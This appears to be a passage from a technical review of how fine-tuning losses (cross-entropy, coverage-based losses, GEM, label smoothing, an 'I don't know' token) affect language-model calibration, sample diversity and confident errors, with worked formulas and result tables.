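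pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Raising p on a single problem always raises this chance, but over a set of problems the average chance can fall even as the average p rises. Suppose one model solves the first of two problems with probability 1 and the second with probability 0, while another model solves each with probability 0.1. With one sample, the first model scores 50% and the second 10%. The second model overtakes the first at seven samples, with 52%, and reaches 81% at 16, while the first stays at 50%.

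Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition problems from a dataset called MATH, training it to give the answer without any working. They tested it on 500 others:

| Passes over the data | pass@1 (%) | pass@16 (%) | pass@256 (%) | pass@4,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 31.4 | 64.5 | 80.0 |
| 3 | 6.5 | 28.7 | 54.5 | 79.2 |
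| 4 | 7.4 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 63.0 |

Over the four passes, accuracy with one sample kept rising, while accuracy with 256 samples fell by almost a third. The model gave steadily more probability to its preferred answers, and by the end only a small share of its very confident answers were right. When such a model is confident in a wrong answer, sampling it again mostly produces the same answer. Easy problems contributed most to the decline. Late in the first pass, training on the easiest ones already lowered accuracy with 256 samples.

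The fall in pass@256 doesn't by itself measure miscalibration, because the probabilities that maximize pass@N depend on N. Suppose a problem has two candidate answers, correct with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. With one sample, the best policy is always to give the first answer. With two, it is to give the first with probability 0.7, which is the calibrated value. With 256, it is to choose almost evenly between them, so even a perfectly calibrated model would be too confident. The evidence of overconfidence in the usual sense is that so many of the confident answers were wrong.

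### A loss that matches the number of samples

The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose, direct coverage optimisation, replaces −log p with the negative logarithm of the chance of success in N samples:

loss = −log(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

For N = 1 the factor is always 1. For N = 256 it is 0.88 when p is 0.001, 0.21 when p is 0.01, and less than 0.0001 when p is 0.05. Training therefore almost stops increasing an answer's probability once that probability is well above 1/N. Like focal loss, this loss keeps falling until p = 1, but its gradient becomes small much earlier.

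Models trained this way were less confident and did better with many samples but worse with few. No single training value of N was best throughout; results were best when N was close to the number of samples in the test. The effect was smaller when the model learned from worked solutions. After five training passes, cross-entropy gave 9.9% with one sample and 60.9% with 64, against 7.8% and 64.3% for an approximate version of the new loss. Cross-entropy also caused less overconfidence in this setting, and its pass@64 hardly declined.

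In formal theorem proving, a model chooses each step of a proof, and Chen and colleagues applied the factor to every step. On one benchmark, with 4,000 attempts per theorem, the model trained with the best setting proved 39.5% of the theorems, and the one trained with cross-entropy proved 37.4%. Combining models trained with five different settings, including plain cross-entropy, raised the figure to 43.6%. The cross-entropy model alone reached only 39.5% with the same total number of attempts, so much of the gain came from combining models that searched in different ways.

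### Keeping other answers possible

Users also sample repeatedly when there is no single right answer. In *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) criticize cross-entropy for lowering the logit of every token except the one in the training example, no matter how suitable the others are. If the example reads "I like coffee", training keeps making "tea" less likely for as long as it runs.

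Their method, GEM, replaces the model's probabilities p_k in the gradient with sharpened ones:

q_k proportional to p_k^(1/β), with β between 0 and 1

If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and the third is correct, a step of cross-entropy changes their logits in proportion to −0.4, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.1. With β = 0.7, the value in the main experiments, GEM changes them in proportion to −0.46, −0.31, 0.83 and −0.06. GEM lowers the logit of the most likely wrong token more than cross-entropy does, and that of the least likely one less. The difference grows as training goes on. Once the correct token has nearly all the probability, GEM lowers the logit of a wrong token at 0.001 only about a twentieth as much as cross-entropy would.

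Training stops completely only in the limiting case β = 0, where the method corrects the model's top choice if it is wrong and otherwise does nothing. With β = 0.7 and one fixed answer, the logits can still grow without limit, but more slowly. Where answers vary, the optimum is flatter than the true distribution. If 90% of responses continue one way and 10% another, the ideal GEM model assigns them probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18. Like label smoothing, GEM therefore preserves diversity by making the model somewhat underconfident.

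Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three passes on general instructions. The entropy of its output was 0.42 with cross-entropy, 0.41 with added weight decay and 0.76 with GEM. On a set of programming problems, GEM raised the chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct from 75.5% to 82.5%, while accuracy with a single attempt barely changed. GEM also reduced forgetting. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on six standard tests by 1.5 points with cross-entropy and by 0.3 with GEM. Li and colleagues measured diversity and accuracy but not calibration.

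### Label smoothing over a vocabulary

Huang and colleagues did measure calibration. They fine-tuned models on three instruction sets, with and without label smoothing of strength 0.1. The table gives ECE on MMLU in percent, without and with smoothing:

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13.4 → 9.4 | 9.6 → 2.8 | 7.1 → 1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.3 → 7.3 | 5.0 → 1.2 | 3.8 → 1.6 |
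| Gemma-2-2B | 34.3 → 12.5 | 34.1 → 2.0 | 35.3 → 1.6 |

Smoothing lowered the error in every case and changed accuracy by about a point at most. Without smoothing, the error of Llama-3-8B was three times as high after training on the Alpaca instruction set as after training on OpenHermes.

Smoothing helped less in the smaller Llama 3 models, which have 3 billion and 1 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues attribute this to a limit on confidence. A model computes its logits from a hidden vector with D components, and if the components and the weights are bounded, the length of the logit vector can grow only in proportion to √D. For example, with a logit vector of length 10, the top token can have a probability of at most 0.41 in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 0.08 in one of 256,000. A small model with a large vocabulary may therefore be unable to become overconfident, in which case smoothing's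 penalty on confidence has nothing to correct.

Gemma-2-2B doesn't fit this explanation well. It has a vocabulary of 256,000 and a fairly small D of 2,304, yet without smoothing it had by far the highest ECE. Huang and colleagues point to the cap on the model's logits, but a cap should make extreme confidence harder.

Smoothing can also fail badly when the model has to write its answer. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) trained models on one set of factual questions, PopQA, and tested them on another, TriviaQA. With label smoothing, the calibration error reached 1.0 in the worst case, the highest value possible, while the paper's own method averaged 0.067. The uniform part of the smoothed label may be the cause. A model that matched the smoothed labels exactly would spread 10% of its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary, so if it sampled 20 tokens, there would be an 88%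 chance that at least one was picked at random from the vocabulary. Multiple-choice tests don't reveal this problem because they compare only the probabilities of the listed options.

### An "I don't know" token

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, give a language model something like an outlier class. They add one new token to the vocabulary, meaning "I don't know" (IDK), and continue pretraining on ordinary text. Their method needs no collection of outliers, because it uses the model's own mistakes. When the model's top choice is wrong, part of the target probability moves from the correct token to the IDK token:

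λ = Π × (1 − p_correct / p_max), with Π = 0.5

The correct token's target probability is 1 − λ. Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and the model gives "Germany" 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for IDK. When the model's top choice is correct, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy plus a penalty, −log(1 − p_IDK), for any probability on IDK.

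With Π at 0.5, IDK never gets a larger share of the target than the correct token. It can still become the model's top choice, because it is the same token across prompts, while the correct tokens differ. If the model can't distinguish three prompts with three different answers, and λ is 0.4 for each, the average target is 0.4 for IDK and 0.2 for each answer. λ, which Cohen and colleagues call an uncertainty factor, measures how far the correct token's probability falls below that of the model's top token. If the top token has probability 0.10 and the correct token 0.09, the model is very unsure, but λ is only 0.05.

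They trained Mistral-7B this way on about a billion tokens. In the results, precision is the percentage of attempted answers that were correct, and recall is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly. The third method samples several answers and abstains unless most of them agree.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
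| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Agreement between samples | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| IDK token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the token removed many wrong answers without reducing the number of correct ones. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure facts, it removed many correct answers too. Out of 1,000 questions, the original model gets 355 right and 645 wrong. The trained model attempts about 262 and gets 205 right and 57 wrong, so it avoids more than nine tenths of the errors but loses two fifths of the correct answers. Further training on the same text with plain cross-entropy changed the results little, so the gain came from the new loss and not from new knowledge.

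Without the limit Π and the added penalty, training also collapsed, and the model predicted IDK almost everywhere. Even with them, training failed for the two smallest models tested, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because the new token's initial probability was so low that the computer rounded it to zero. The method made Mistral-7B's summaries very slightly worse. The loss also applies to every token, including places where many continuations are acceptable and there is no fact to know. Cohen and colleagues suggest restricting it to words such as names.

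### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confident errors persist after pretraining because models can score worse when they decline to answer. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing has the higher expected score whenever a guess has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use this kind of grading. Under it, the IDK token lowers Mistral-7B's score on PopQA from 355 to 205.

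They propose stating a confidence target t in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the chance of being correct is c, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when c is greater than t. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.75 gives a penalty of 3. (The paper prints 2 for the latter, but its formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 1, the PopQA scores would be −290 for the original model and about 148 for the one with the IDK token.

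The first half of the argument is that pretraining leads to errors even in a model that is not overconfident. If the training text mentions someone's birthday once or never, a calibrated model spreads its probability over many dates, and whatever date it produces is probably wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for such arbitrary facts, a calibrated model's error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always declining to answer, but it would then no longer match the distribution of the training text, which minimizing cross-entropy requires.

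A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities can therefore still state a falsehood without hedging, because its wording need not reflect those probabilities. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%, so hedging gave some information about whether an answer was wrong, but not much. This agrees with the account of Kalai and colleagues but does not test the cause they propose. They report no experiment that trains the same model under two grading schemes and compares how often it guesses.

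### How far the parallel with domain bias goes

For a language model, the closest equivalents of the source and target domains are the fine-tuning set and whatever people ask the model afterwards. In both settings, fitting a small set repeatedly with cross-entropy raises confidence faster than accuracy, and the excess confidence also appears on other data. Chen and colleagues saw this excess confidence on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition outside their fine-tuning data.

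But the overconfidence also appears on familiar material. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared a medically fine-tuned model with a general instruction-tuned one on two tasks involving specialist jargon, and the medical model was more overconfident on both. Together with the multilingual result, this looks more like a general rise in confidence than a dependence on features of the fine-tuning domain.

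Huang and colleagues offer an explanation based on features. They treat the instruction set as the source and the test as the target, and cite a theorem whose upper bound on the target's calibration error grows as features become more redundant. Other studies have found that fine-tuning makes features less diverse. However, a higher upper bound doesn't mean a larger error, and the theorem assumes that each individual feature has the same distribution in both domains, which would often be false in a real change of domain.

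Class-level bias applies to language models only by analogy. A network with six vehicle classes has to label a horse as a vehicle, but a language model uses the same vocabulary for every prompt and can spell out almost any answer, including "I don't know". The IDK token makes abstaining easier to train and detect, but the model could already abstain without it. A multiple-choice question with no correct option is much closer to an image classifier's fixed list of classes. The loss of diversity that Li and colleagues describe is also a different problem, since it can affect prompts exactly like those in the fine-tuning set.

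Tests of accuracy outside the fine-tuning domain give mixed results. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which reasoning models trained mainly by supervised fine-tuning often became too specialised, while reinforcement learning better preserved transferable skills. Nakkiran and colleagues, however, report that models trained on rewards or preferences were worse calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy. If overconfidence and dependence on the source domain always went together, we would expect the opposite ranking in calibration. The comparisons involve different models and tasks, so they don't settle the matter, but they don't support a simple link between the two problems.

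*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the apparent specialisation came from stopping training too soon. When models were fine-tuned on long worked solutions, their performance in other domains first fell, then recovered and improved with further training. Checked, good-quality solutions consistently improved performance across domains, while poor ones hurt it broadly. Safety got worse even as reasoning improved. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, by contrast, extra passes over answers without worked solutions steadily reduced the number of problems the model could solve with repeated sampling. The two studies measured different things, but they suggest that whether longer cross-entropy training ties a language model to its fine-tuning data probably depends on what those data contain.
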